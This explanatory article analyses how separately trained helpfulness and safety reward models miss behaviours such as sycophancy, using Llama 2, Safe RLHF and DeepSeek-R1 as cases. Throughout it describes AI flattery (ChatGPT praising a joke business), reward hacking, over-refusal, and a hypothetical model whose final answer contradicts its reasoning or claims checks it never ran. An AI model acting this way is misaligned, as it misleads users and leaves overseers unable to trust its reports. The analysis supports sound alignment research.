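# Coverage gaps between separately trained judges of helpfulness and harmlessness

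## Training a language model with separate judges for helpfulness and harm

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT start out as language models that predict text. Developers then have the model write answers, score those answers with other trained models, and train the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Several developers have used two scorers, one for how helpful an answer is and one for how harmful it is. Each scorer is a judge, meaning any trained model that scores or classifies another model's answers. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

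In the spring of 2025, a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had called a joke business selling "shit on a stick" a genius idea and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists the same exchange alongside a worse one, in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking their medication.

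OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's underlying model within days because of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or of their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users trying to do direct harm, and no pre-launch test tracked sycophancy.

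The episode is an imperfect example, because OpenAI trains on many reward signals, not two, and those safety tests were checks before launch rather than judges inside the training. But a simplified version with two judges shows how the failure happens. The helpfulness judge learned from users' approval, and people with business plans tend to approve of praise, so the flattering reply gets a high score. The safety judge learned from examples of dangerous content, and the reply passes because it contains no weapons, threats or slurs. The user loses 30,000 dollars even though both judges work as their developers built them.

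The evidence is mixed on how strongly approval favours flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants on advice about personal conflicts. Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than the non-sycophantic ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker preference in three large datasets of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The preference was often largest where the user was right. A judge trained on approval may well score the flattering reply higher, depending on whose approval it learned from and on what questions.

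The two questions that matter for any such pair of judges are what both of them miss and what happens when they disagree. The business plan raises the first. It shows a coverage gap, which is a kind of behaviour that no judge in the system scores correctly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second with someone asking how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organised answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so the two judges rank the same answers in opposite orders. Developers can see this kind of disagreement, called a boundary conflict, in the scores, but the praised business plan produces no conflict for them to see.

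### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The standard way to build and use these judges is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins with people comparing answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a crowdworker types a message to a model, reads two possible replies and picks one. This produces a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better answer. The labels are noisy. Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

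People cannot label every answer a policy writes to hundreds of thousands of training prompts, so developers train a reward model to predict the labels. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next word.

Turning pairs into numbers takes a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B has score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

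$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Say the flattering reply to the business plan scores 2.0 and a frank review scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.5</sup>), or about 0.82. The reward model predicts that 82 people in 100 would pick the flattery. Training compares such predictions with the actual labels through the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

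The loss is about 0.20 if the annotator picked the flattery and about 1.70 if the annotator picked the frank review. In the second case, training shifts the reward model's parameters to narrow or reverse the gap between the two scores. Over all the pairs, the scores come to reflect what this group of annotators tended to choose.

Only the gap enters the formula. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. A judge trained purely on pairs can therefore put answers in order, but its scores contain no line between acceptable and unacceptable, and a safety judge often needs one. (Dai and colleagues get theirs by adding a safe-or-unsafe label to each answer.)

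Developers also adjust the loss. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the team at Meta trained reward models for its chat models by subtracting a margin from the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The margin was large where annotators had called the chosen answer significantly better, so the reward model had to score those pairs further apart. Even so, the finished helpfulness reward model matched the annotators on 80.7% of the pairs with a significantly better answer, but on only 54.7% of those where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure, close to the 50% expected by chance.

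The next step trains the policy using the reward model's scores instead of annotators' judgments. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Bai and colleagues did this with about 506,000 prompts, 369,000 of them written by another language model. Nobody compared answers to most of those prompts.

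That substitution fails if training goes on long enough. A reward model overrates some answers, and training pushes the policy toward them because they score highest, a problem called reward hacking. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their preference pairs in half, training one reward model on each half, and then training a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other.

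The usual brake is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from where it started:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{judge}} - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \parallel \text{starting policy})$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's answers differ from the starting policy's. It is the average, over many answers that the policy now writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting policy. An answer that has become about twenty times as likely contributes 3. The weight λ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

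In practice the penalty can be very small. Bai and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, and their divergence typically stayed under 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points. They thought it might be completely unnecessary. By the formula above, a gap of 0.1 points moves a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. Touvron and colleagues used a weight of 0.005 or 0.01, depending on model size, and found the penalty useful for keeping training stable and limiting reward hacking. The two papers' weights are not directly comparable because their score scales differ. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a parameter that works in the opposite direction. It measures optimisation pressure, so a larger value pushes the policy harder toward high-reward answers and further from its starting point.

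For the business plan, the penalty offers limited protection because it measures how far the policy has moved, not whether the move was an improvement. If the starting policy already flattered people a fair amount, flattery incurs little penalty.

### Where the split came from

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers developed the idea of scoring helpfulness and harm separately, working with models that are now several generations old. This section describes the work of that period, whose terms are still in use.

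In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words partly because they are simple and memorable. They also expected the criteria to conflict when a user asked for help with a harmful activity, since helping the user could harm others, and the best behaviour would be a compromise.

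The early definitions of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness were broader than what judges later learned, and the problems start when developers turn those definitions into labels. A helpful system attempts the task, asks for missing details, and ideally redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of uncertainty. A harmless one is not offensive, refuses to aid dangerous acts, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. A system that praises a hopeless business plan arguably fails to meet all three definitions.

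In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained a language model with separate judges for helpfulness and harm. They collected one dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer and another in which they chose the more harmful one, and mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They collected no separate dataset for honesty, their third criterion. They told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

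The same study measured the conflict that Askell and colleagues had expected. A reward model trained mainly on one of the two datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Some early policies had also overlearned harmlessness and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to flat refusals scoring very well on harmful prompts and being easy to learn, while being helpful is hard. They still kept a joint reward model, a single judge trained on both kinds of label.

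The AI company DeepMind introduced separate judges with its dialogue agent Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained one reward model on which answer people preferred and another to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. The 23 rules included not making threats and not offering financial advice. Training on preference alone made Sparrow more popular but also made it break more rules. They suggest that compliance with some rules stayed weak partly because many of the people choosing the better answer had never done the rule-rating task and may have picked rule-breaking answers without noticing.

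In 2023, Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, because they thought it would be hard for one model to do well at both. The same year, Dai and colleagues at Peking University asked annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness independently, so that the tension between the two would not confuse the annotators. Their harmlessness judge is a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

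Developers continued to train separate judges after that period. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs, with preferences supplied by another language model rather than by people, and a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and only the matching judge supplied its reward. If a request for business advice was filed under helpfulness, the safety judge would not have scored the answer. The company also used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) studies the conflict between the two objectives, comparing judges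 trained on either objective alone with judges trained on a mixture.

### Three places where a safety judge can act

A safety judge can be part of the reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, began with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, using comparisons with no unsafe requests. They then had a language model estimate the probability that simple statements about each answer were true, for instance that it contains an apology or criticises the user's morals. They added a weighted sum of these probabilities, the safety score, to the helpfulness score and trained the policy only on the total. Because the scores are added, a high enough helpfulness score can make up for a poor safety score unless the weights prevent it.

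The harm judge can also act as a constraint during training. Dai and colleagues train the model to maximise the helpfulness score while keeping the cost model's score below a limit, and the weight on harm rises or falls during training. The limit applies to the average cost over many answers, because guaranteeing it for every answer is much harder. An individual answer can therefore be harmful even when the average is within the limit.

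A judge can also act after training, while people are using the model, by filtering replies without changing the policy's parameters. Sparrow worked partly this way. It generated eight replies, four with evidence from a web search and four without, scored them all for preference and rule-breaking, and showed the user the best one. A classifier that screens conversations can instead block a reply altogether. Judging in use requires extra computation for every reply, whereas a judge in the training loop requires none once training ends. Developers can combine the two approaches, and Glaese and colleagues got their best results on both preference and resistance to rule-breaking by doing so.

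A judge trained only on dangerous content doesn't help the user with the business plan in any of these positions, because its labels didn't cover bad advice. If its score is subtracted from the reward, the flattering reply loses nothing. If its score is treated as a cost with a limit, the reply stays below the limit. If it filters finished replies, the reply passes.

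## What each judge is taught, and what the labels leave out

Before training a judge, developers decide which prompts annotators will see, what question annotators will answer about each pair of responses, and which labels to keep. Any of these decisions can leave a kind of behaviour out of the training data. Touvron and colleagues described these decisions for Llama 2 in 2023, in enough detail that a reader can trace a gap from the written instructions to the finished judge. DeepSeek-AI had to make the same decisions for DeepSeek-R1 two years later.

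### Llama 2's two sets of instructions

Llama 2's annotators wrote their own prompts. For each prompt, they saw one answer from each of two versions of the model, picked the better one, and recorded how much better it was on a four-step scale. They followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, which produced two datasets.

Helpfulness meant how well an answer fulfilled the request and gave the information the user wanted. On the safety task, annotators wrote a prompt they believed could draw out unsafe behaviour, then chose the safest answer. The guidelines grouped topics into illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine, money or law. They also covered ways of asking, such as role play, false premises and misspellings.

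Annotators on the safety task were trying to make the model misbehave. Most people who type in a business plan are hoping for good news instead, so a conversation like theirs would more naturally turn up on the helpfulness task, where annotators did not mark answers as safe or unsafe.

The unqualified advice category gives the flattered user some protection, because putting $30,000 into a joke product is a financial decision. Under the guidelines, a good answer first addresses any immediate safety concern, then explains the potential risks to the user, and then adds further information if possible. A reply that calls the plan genius leaves out the risks. If an annotator had written such a prompt for the safety task, they should have preferred the frank review, so Llama 2's safety judge probably covers more than a judge trained only on weapons and slurs. It's hard to say whether that coverage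 extends to an ordinary request for feedback, since the financial examples came from people trying to provoke bad advice.

Annotators also had limited room to apply their own ideas of harm. Meta tested candidates on sensitive topics, on ranking answers and on writing them. To pass, candidates had to agree with the company's criteria on 80% of the answers. This presumably made the labels more consistent, but it also means a harm missing from the guidelines would probably be missing from the labels, even if some annotators would have noticed it.

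### The pairs that Llama 2's developers left out

On the safety task, annotators chose the answer they preferred and marked each answer safe or unsafe. Touvron and colleagues left out every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed that people would prefer the safer answer anyway. Among the remaining pairs, both answers were safe in 47%, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18%. These shares add up to 100%, so they don't show how many pairs were left out.

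Some of the missing pairs were presumably mistakes, since annotators were asked to choose the safest answer and may have slipped when they picked one they had marked unsafe. Others could have been informative. Suppose a prompt makes a dual-use request (one with both legitimate and harmful uses), such as asking how much paracetamol is dangerous. One answer gives the figure and urges the user to call a poison helpline, and the other refuses to discuss it. An annotator might mark the first answer unsafe because of the risk of self-harm, but still prefer it because a worried parent needs the number. That choice is evidence that the answer marked safe was the worse one, and the exclusion rule removes that evidence.

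The effect on the scores follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. Say that for some type of request, annotators who see one safe and one unsafe answer prefer the safe one in 95 pairs out of 100. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9$$

because at that gap the formula predicts exactly 95%. Without the five dissenting pairs, the best gap has no upper limit, since every remaining pair rewards a wider one. Training ends long before the gap becomes infinite (Touvron and colleagues went through the data only once), but no label pulls it back. The judge gets many examples of a safe answer beating an unsafe one and none in which caution cost too much. That could encourage over-refusal, which means declining a request that the model could have answered safely.

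The finished safety judge was very good at telling safe answers from unsafe ones and poor at finer distinctions. It agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, 59.9% of the pairs with two unsafe answers, and 56.9% of the pairs with two safe answers, where guessing would give 50% in each case. Weighting these figures by the shares above gives about 65%, close to the judge's overall accuracy of 64.5%. Part of the weakness must come from the annotators, who disagree more about similar answers. But an annotator who didn't think of flattery as unsafe would label both the flattering reply and the frank review safe, and the judge was least reliable on pairs with two safe answers.

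Touvron and colleagues tried to improve the judge by adding a loss term that trains it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. At a score threshold of 0.5, the judge then identified 90.4% of unsafe answers, up from 73.0%. Its accuracy on pairs with two safe answers rose only from 56.0% to 56.9%.

### Shared data and shared origins

Llama 2's two judges were trained on overlapping data. The safety judge was trained on all of Meta's safety pairs and Anthropic's published harmlessness pairs, with helpfulness pairs making up about 10% of the mixture. The helpfulness judge was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness pairs, plus samples from the safety pairs and from public datasets.

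The 10% of helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe. This is probably because safety guidelines give little basis for choosing between two harmless answers, so annotators pick the better one, and helpfulness pairs teach the judge to do the same. If so, the safety judge's score for a harmless answer partly measures helpfulness, and approval of the flattering reply by both judges counts as less than two independent approvals.

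Anthropic's data also relied on a different definition of harm. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant, whereas Meta screened its annotators for agreement with its criteria. Meta trained Llama 2's safety judge on both sets of labels as if the two groups had used the same definition.

Both judges also started as copies of the chat model. Touvron and colleagues wanted the judges to have all of the chat model's knowledge, because a judge with less could favour invented facts. But if the chat model has learned a common misconception, both judges probably start with it too.

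The helpfulness pairs were probably the safety judge's main exposure to users who weren't trying to break the model. That exposure matters for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Touvron and colleagues collected 210 of these, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and tested them on versions of the chat model trained with different amounts of safety data. The model refused more legitimate requests as the safety data increased. Such refusals stayed rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on the 210 difficult ones. The model sometimes struggled with words like "bomb" that often appear in unsafe text. The experiment varied the chat model's training data, not the judge's, so it doesn't prove that the judge had the same weakness. But the judge learned from the same kind of hostile prompts, in which alarming words usually accompany alarming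 requests.

### Two rankings for the same pair in Safe RLHF

Each pair of answers in Llama 2's data has one preference label, made under either the helpfulness or the safety guidelines. Dai and colleagues had annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, given its question, and then rank every pair for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. A detailed answer about becoming a serial killer can rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness, and both rankings are used in training. Dai and colleagues could therefore see a boundary conflict in the labels for each pair, whereas Llama 2's developers could see one only by running both trained judges on the same answers.

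The safe-or-unsafe label depends on 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, including aiding or inciting it
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violations
- drug abuse, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour, "such as lying or cheating"
- sexually explicit and adult content
- controversial topics and politics
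- misinformation about ethics, laws and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of the 14 harm categories, but an answer whose harm fits none of them still counts as safe. Helpfulness depends on clarity, relevance and quality.

People don't naturally keep the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings apart. In early consultations, Dai and colleagues learned that crowdworkers could have trouble with dimensions that researchers had separated artificially. The team wrote one guide to the harm categories and another on how the two rankings differ. They also required candidates to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time, and kept 70 out of about 200.

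The cost model, their harm judge, learns from the harmlessness ranking and the safe-or-unsafe labels together. For one pair, leaving out a small term that keeps the scores from growing too large, its loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(C_{\text{more}} - C_{\text{less}}) - \log \sigma(s_{\text{more}}\, C_{\text{more}}) - \log \sigma(s_{\text{less}}\, C_{\text{less}})$$

Here *C*<sub>more</sub> is the score of the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful, and *C*<sub>less</sub> is the score of the other answer. The label *s* is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. The other two terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

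This loss makes the coverage gap worse than a simple lack of data would. Suppose that early in training the cost model gives the flattering reply a score of 1, which counts as harmful. Annotators go through the 14 categories, find none that applies, and mark the reply safe. The reply's term in the loss is −log σ(−1), or about 1.31, and would fall to 0.13 if the score were −2, so training lowers the score. A judge that had never seen flattery might have scored it either way, but this one has learned from the labels that flattery is safe.

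The harmlessness ranking could correct this a little. Annotators rank pairs even when both answers are safe, so an annotator who thinks the flattery could hurt the user can rank it as more harmful than the frank review. The cost model should then give the flattery a higher cost than the frank review, with both still below zero. But the cost model learned the rankings less well than the labels. In the first round of training, it matched 95.6% of the safe-or-unsafe labels and 74.5% of the rankings. A later version, trained on data from all three rounds, matched 85.8% of the labels and 70.4% of the rankings.

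Dai and colleagues' system handled only single exchanges, so no label covered a whole conversation. A model may agree with a user a little more in each of twenty messages without ever writing a reply that an annotator would mark unsafe.

### Flattery and falsehood under the two labelling schemes

A reply can tell users something untrue by flattering them or by making a confident mistake. Two examples of confident mistakes are the claim that the Suez Canal opened in 1879 (it opened in 1869) and the claim that burning charcoal indoors is fine with a window open (the carbon monoxide can kill). The table compares each mistaken reply with a correct answer, and the flattering reply with a frank review. The entries are what the written instructions imply, not experimental results.

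| Label | Flattering reply to the business plan | Wrong date for the Suez Canal | Wrong advice about charcoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues: helpfulness choice | Can win, because users often like praise | Can win if the annotator doesn't check | Can win if the annotator doesn't know the danger |
| Touvron and colleagues: safety choice | Loses if someone writes such a prompt and applies the rule about explaining risks | Unlikely to come up | Loses if the annotator knows the danger |
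| Dai and colleagues: safe or unsafe | Safe, unless the annotator counts it as lying | Safe | Unsafe if the annotator knows the danger |
| Dai and colleagues: helpfulness ranking | Can win | Can win if the annotator doesn't check | Can win if the annotator doesn't know the danger |
| Dai and colleagues: harmlessness ranking | May lose | No clear difference | Loses if the annotator knows the danger |

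Dai and colleagues' category for lying or cheating may not cover all three replies, because its description doesn't specify whose lying it means. It could mean an answer that is itself a lie, or one that helps the user lie, for instance by writing a fake sick note. An annotator who took the broader view would still have to decide that the praise was insincere, which the text of the reply does not show. The misinformation category is clearer, and covers the charcoal advice but not the canal.

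Most of the entries also depend on what the annotator knows. A "safe" label means an annotator looked for certain problems and found none. Training treats it the same as a label from an expert who checked every fact. Neither scheme has a separate label for truth. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to be truthful when writing examples for the chat model to imitate, but the judges learned from comparisons, where a false answer loses only if the annotator notices it's false.

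### A longer list of harms

The obvious remedy is to list more kinds of harm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) expanded the Peking University work into a public dataset with 19 harm categories and three severity levels. It contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, 46% of them unsafe. It also has 166,800 comparisons, some with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness and some with a single overall preference that weighs both. People and AI systems labelled the data jointly, which made the labels more consistent than those in the group's earlier dataset, BeaverTails.

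Some of the additions could help with the examples above. Mental manipulation is now a category, and some flattery might fall under it. The overview of the annotation process also lists accuracy and correct guidance as criteria, along with quality, clarity and harmlessness, so an answer with the wrong date for the canal is more likely to lose a comparison.

The list of 19 categories still limits the data, because the prompts come from it. Ji and colleagues wrote guidelines and example prompts for each category, then had language models generate more, one category at a time. One model wrote 63.6% of the prompts, and another, which had been trained not to refuse, wrote 14%. This method fills the categories efficiently but does little to reveal harms outside them. For example, a prompt about a hopeless business plan gets into the dataset only if someone has already thought of praise as a possible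 harm.

The severity levels fit some harms better than others. Minor harm is short-term, and the person recovers from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks a law and requires professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm often affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. Losing $30,000 on bad advice is too serious for the minor level, but it breaks no law and no authority will step in. An annotator could reasonably mark the reply that gave the advice as minor, moderate or not harmful at all.

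Judges trained on these labels were weakest on minor harms. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier that told safe answers from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy. When it also had to give the severity, it correctly identified 85% of the moderate cases, 64% of the severe ones and only 47% of the minor ones. Minor cases made up only about 14% of the unsafe answers. In longer lists of harms, the categories are finer and overlap more. Annotators often applied "economic crime" and "white-collar crime" to the same answers, with a correlation of 0.55, and they did not always agree on which category an answer belonged to.

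### DeepSeek-R1's judges and what each one reads

DeepSeek-AI's two judges differed in who labelled the data, what kind of label was used, and which part of an answer the judge saw. The details are in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper.

The labels for the helpfulness judge came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company. It compared each pair of answers four times, in random order because language models can favour whichever answer comes first. The researchers averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. They also made sure the preferred and rejected answers were about the same length overall, so the judge would not learn to reward length. This left 66,000 pairs for training.

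Under the instructions in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek-V3 must first write its own answer, compare both candidates with it, and correct any mistakes or inaccurate information. It must then consider whether each candidate is helpful, relevant and concise, and what important information is missing. These instructions check for falsehood more directly than either labelling scheme in the table. If the model has learned when the Suez Canal opened, it will mark down the answer with the wrong date. It will also mark down the answer praising the business plan if it treats the plan's risks as important missing information.

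But the check can only be as good as DeepSeek-V3's own answer. If that answer also has the date wrong, the correct candidate looks mistaken, and if DeepSeek-V3 tends to flatter, it compares the candidates with a flattering answer. DeepSeek-V3 could rate an answer slightly or significantly better. If these ratings count as one and two points, a pair rated "slightly better" all four times averages exactly 1, and the filter on close pairs removes it. The helpfulness judge would then have learned mostly from clear differences, with few examples of a reply that is just a little too kind.

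Guo and colleagues report that the safety judge learned from answers labeled individually as safe or unsafe. According to the supplement, however, both judges learned from ranked responses. Unlike a safe-or-unsafe label, a ranking can record that one safe answer is somewhat worse for the user than another, so the difference affects what the safety judge could have learned.

The safety judge also scored fewer prompts during the policy's training. The supplement lists 66,000 general questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. Only the matching judge scored each question, so the safety judge scored about 15% of them.

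DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before its final answer. The helpfulness judge scored only the final answer, because Guo and colleagues wanted to reward usefulness to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety judge scored the reasoning as well, since harmful content can appear there too. Both choices are sensible on their own, but together they mean that the reasoning was judged for safety and not for helpfulness.

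Suppose the model reasons that the business plan has no market and the user will probably lose the money, then calls the idea brilliant in its final answer. Or suppose it tells the user that it double-checked the revenue figures, when its reasoning contains no such check. Either answer may look fine by itself, because the dishonesty shows only when someone compares it with the reasoning. If the prompt is in the helpfulness set, the only judge that supplies a reward receives the final answer without the reasoning. If it's in the safety set, the safety judge receives both parts, but it was trained to detect risks, biases and harmful content, and may find none. Catching the mismatch would require a judge that receives both parts and is trained on labels for whether they agree.

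## Why combining two scores cannot detect what neither measures

The combination rule is the formula that turns the two judges' scores into one reward. Its only inputs are those scores, and in a coverage gap they don't contain the information it needs. A developer who learns that both judges approve of the flattering reply might try a new rule because it requires no new labels, but the new rule would lack the same information.

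### Four sources of a coverage gap

The simplest cause of a coverage gap is that nobody labelled the trait. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested judges on questions such as whether an AI would say it should shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals. A judge trained on helpfulness and harmlessness labels preferred the harmless answer clearly less often than a judge trained on labels about power-seeking and similar traits.

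Labels may also exist only for inputs unlike those the judge must score, as with Llama 2's financial examples, which came from hostile prompts. The mismatch is larger when a judge trained on chats scores an agent, a model that takes actions with software tools. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a test of whether a small safety classifier represents the same underlying case similarly in different settings. At first, an example's closest match in the classifier's internal representation came from the same case only 3% of the time. Ordinary safety training raised this to 18%, and training designed to pull representations of the same case together raised it to 43%.

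A third source is guidelines that each leave the trait to the other judge. Suppose a user asks how to take a new blood-pressure tablet and mentions that they also take ibuprofen. The reply explains the timing clearly but doesn't mention that the two drugs can interact badly. If the helpfulness guidelines leave medical risk to the safety team, and the safety guidelines cover only harmful statements and leave omissions to the helpfulness team, neither judge learns to mark the reply down. The harm judge used for evaluation in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) has similarly narrow instructions. It rates the harm that an answer itself delivers and gives off-topic answers the lowest harm rating. That is reasonable as long as another judge checks whether the answer was useful.

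Finally, some harms show only when a judge sees two pieces of evidence together. An agent may have good reasons to open a customer file and good reasons to email an outside address, but emailing the file to that address is a privacy breach. A judge that scores each action separately can approve both. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models this theoretically by assuming that a fixed share of tool pairs each add their own way to fail. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so the number of pairs to check grows much faster than the number of tools. Some classifiers now read both sides of a conversation for a similar reason.

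The remedy for a coverage gap depends on its source, but none of the remedies changes the combination rule. Missing labels require new labels, and unlike inputs require more varied inputs. Divided guidelines need rewriting, and split evidence requires changing what the judge reads.

### The equal-scores argument

A combination rule is a function *f*(*h*, *s*) of the helpfulness score *h* and the safety score *s*. If a flattering reply and a frank review both get *h* = 1.5 and *s* = 2, both receive the reward *f*(1.5, 2), whatever *f* is. The developer can add the scores, multiply them, take the lower one, reject everything below a safety threshold or train a neural network on the two numbers, and the rewards will still be equal. Changing the weights from prompt to prompt doesn't help either, because both replies answer the same prompt.

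Two answers seldom receive exactly the same pair of scores, but the argument also applies to groups of answers. If the flattering answers to a prompt have the same distribution of score pairs as the frank ones, they have the same distribution of rewards under any rule that uses only those scores. A rule that also used the text of the answers could separate the two groups, but it would amount to a third judge.

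Flattery is a harder case, because it tends to raise *h*. Almost any sensible rule is non-decreasing in *h*, meaning that a more helpful answer never gets a lower reward when safety is the same:

$$f(h + \delta,\, s) \ge f(h,\, s) \quad \text{for } \delta > 0$$

If flattery adds δ to the helpfulness score and doesn't change the safety score, no such rule penalises it. At best, the rule gives no extra credit for flattery, for example because it caps the credit for helpfulness.

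A developer could deliberately violate the condition by penalising any answer with a helpfulness score above 1.8. This would penalise a flattering reply that scored 2.0 but not a frank review that scored 0.5. It would also penalise an excellent explanation of photosynthesis that deserved its score of 2.0.

Reweighting can help if either score responds to the trait in the right direction. If flattery lowers *s* even slightly, a larger weight on *s* can make flattery reduce the combined score, though it also makes some other answers worse. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns this more tractable kind of failure, in which a fixed weighted sum can steer training toward whichever quality is easiest to improve, even when every individual score is valid. A better rule for combining the scores can help because the separate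 scores still contain the information that the sum discards.

Replacing the two judges with a joint reward model doesn't close the gap by itself. If its labels leave out flattery, it can give the flattering and frank replies the same score, or prefer the flattering one. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova tested small judges on four sets of pairs in which the worse answer looks deceptively helpful. Judges trained only on helpfulness picked the better answer in 21% to 41% of cases, depending on the set, and joint judges in 21% to 43%. Guessing would give 50%. (Judges trained only on harmlessness did better on these tests.)

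### How much a small bonus changes the policy

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Write *b* for the weight on the KL penalty, the charge for moving away from the starting policy. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the policy would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/b}$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting policy, *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer and *r* is its reward. The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes the rescaling:

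$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/b}$$

Suppose flattery adds 0.2 to the reward, flattering and frank answers otherwise score alike, and *b* is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. If 5% of the starting policy's answers flatter, the odds start at 1 to 19, or 0.053, and rise to 0.39, so about 28% of the trained policy's answers flatter.

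Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus as small as 0.2 corresponds to people choosing the flattering answer 55% of the time. That is close to the largest preference for agreeable answers that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in their three datasets. With the weakest preference they found, the bonus would be about 0.03, and flattery would rise only from 5% to 6.6%. These figures assume that the judge learned the preference exactly and that agreeableness alone caused it.

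A *b* of 0.1 is also mild. Llama 2 used 0.01 as one of its two values, and at that setting a bonus of 0.2 would multiply the odds by about 485 million, making practically every answer flatter the user. Real training stops well before that point, and score scales differ between projects, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

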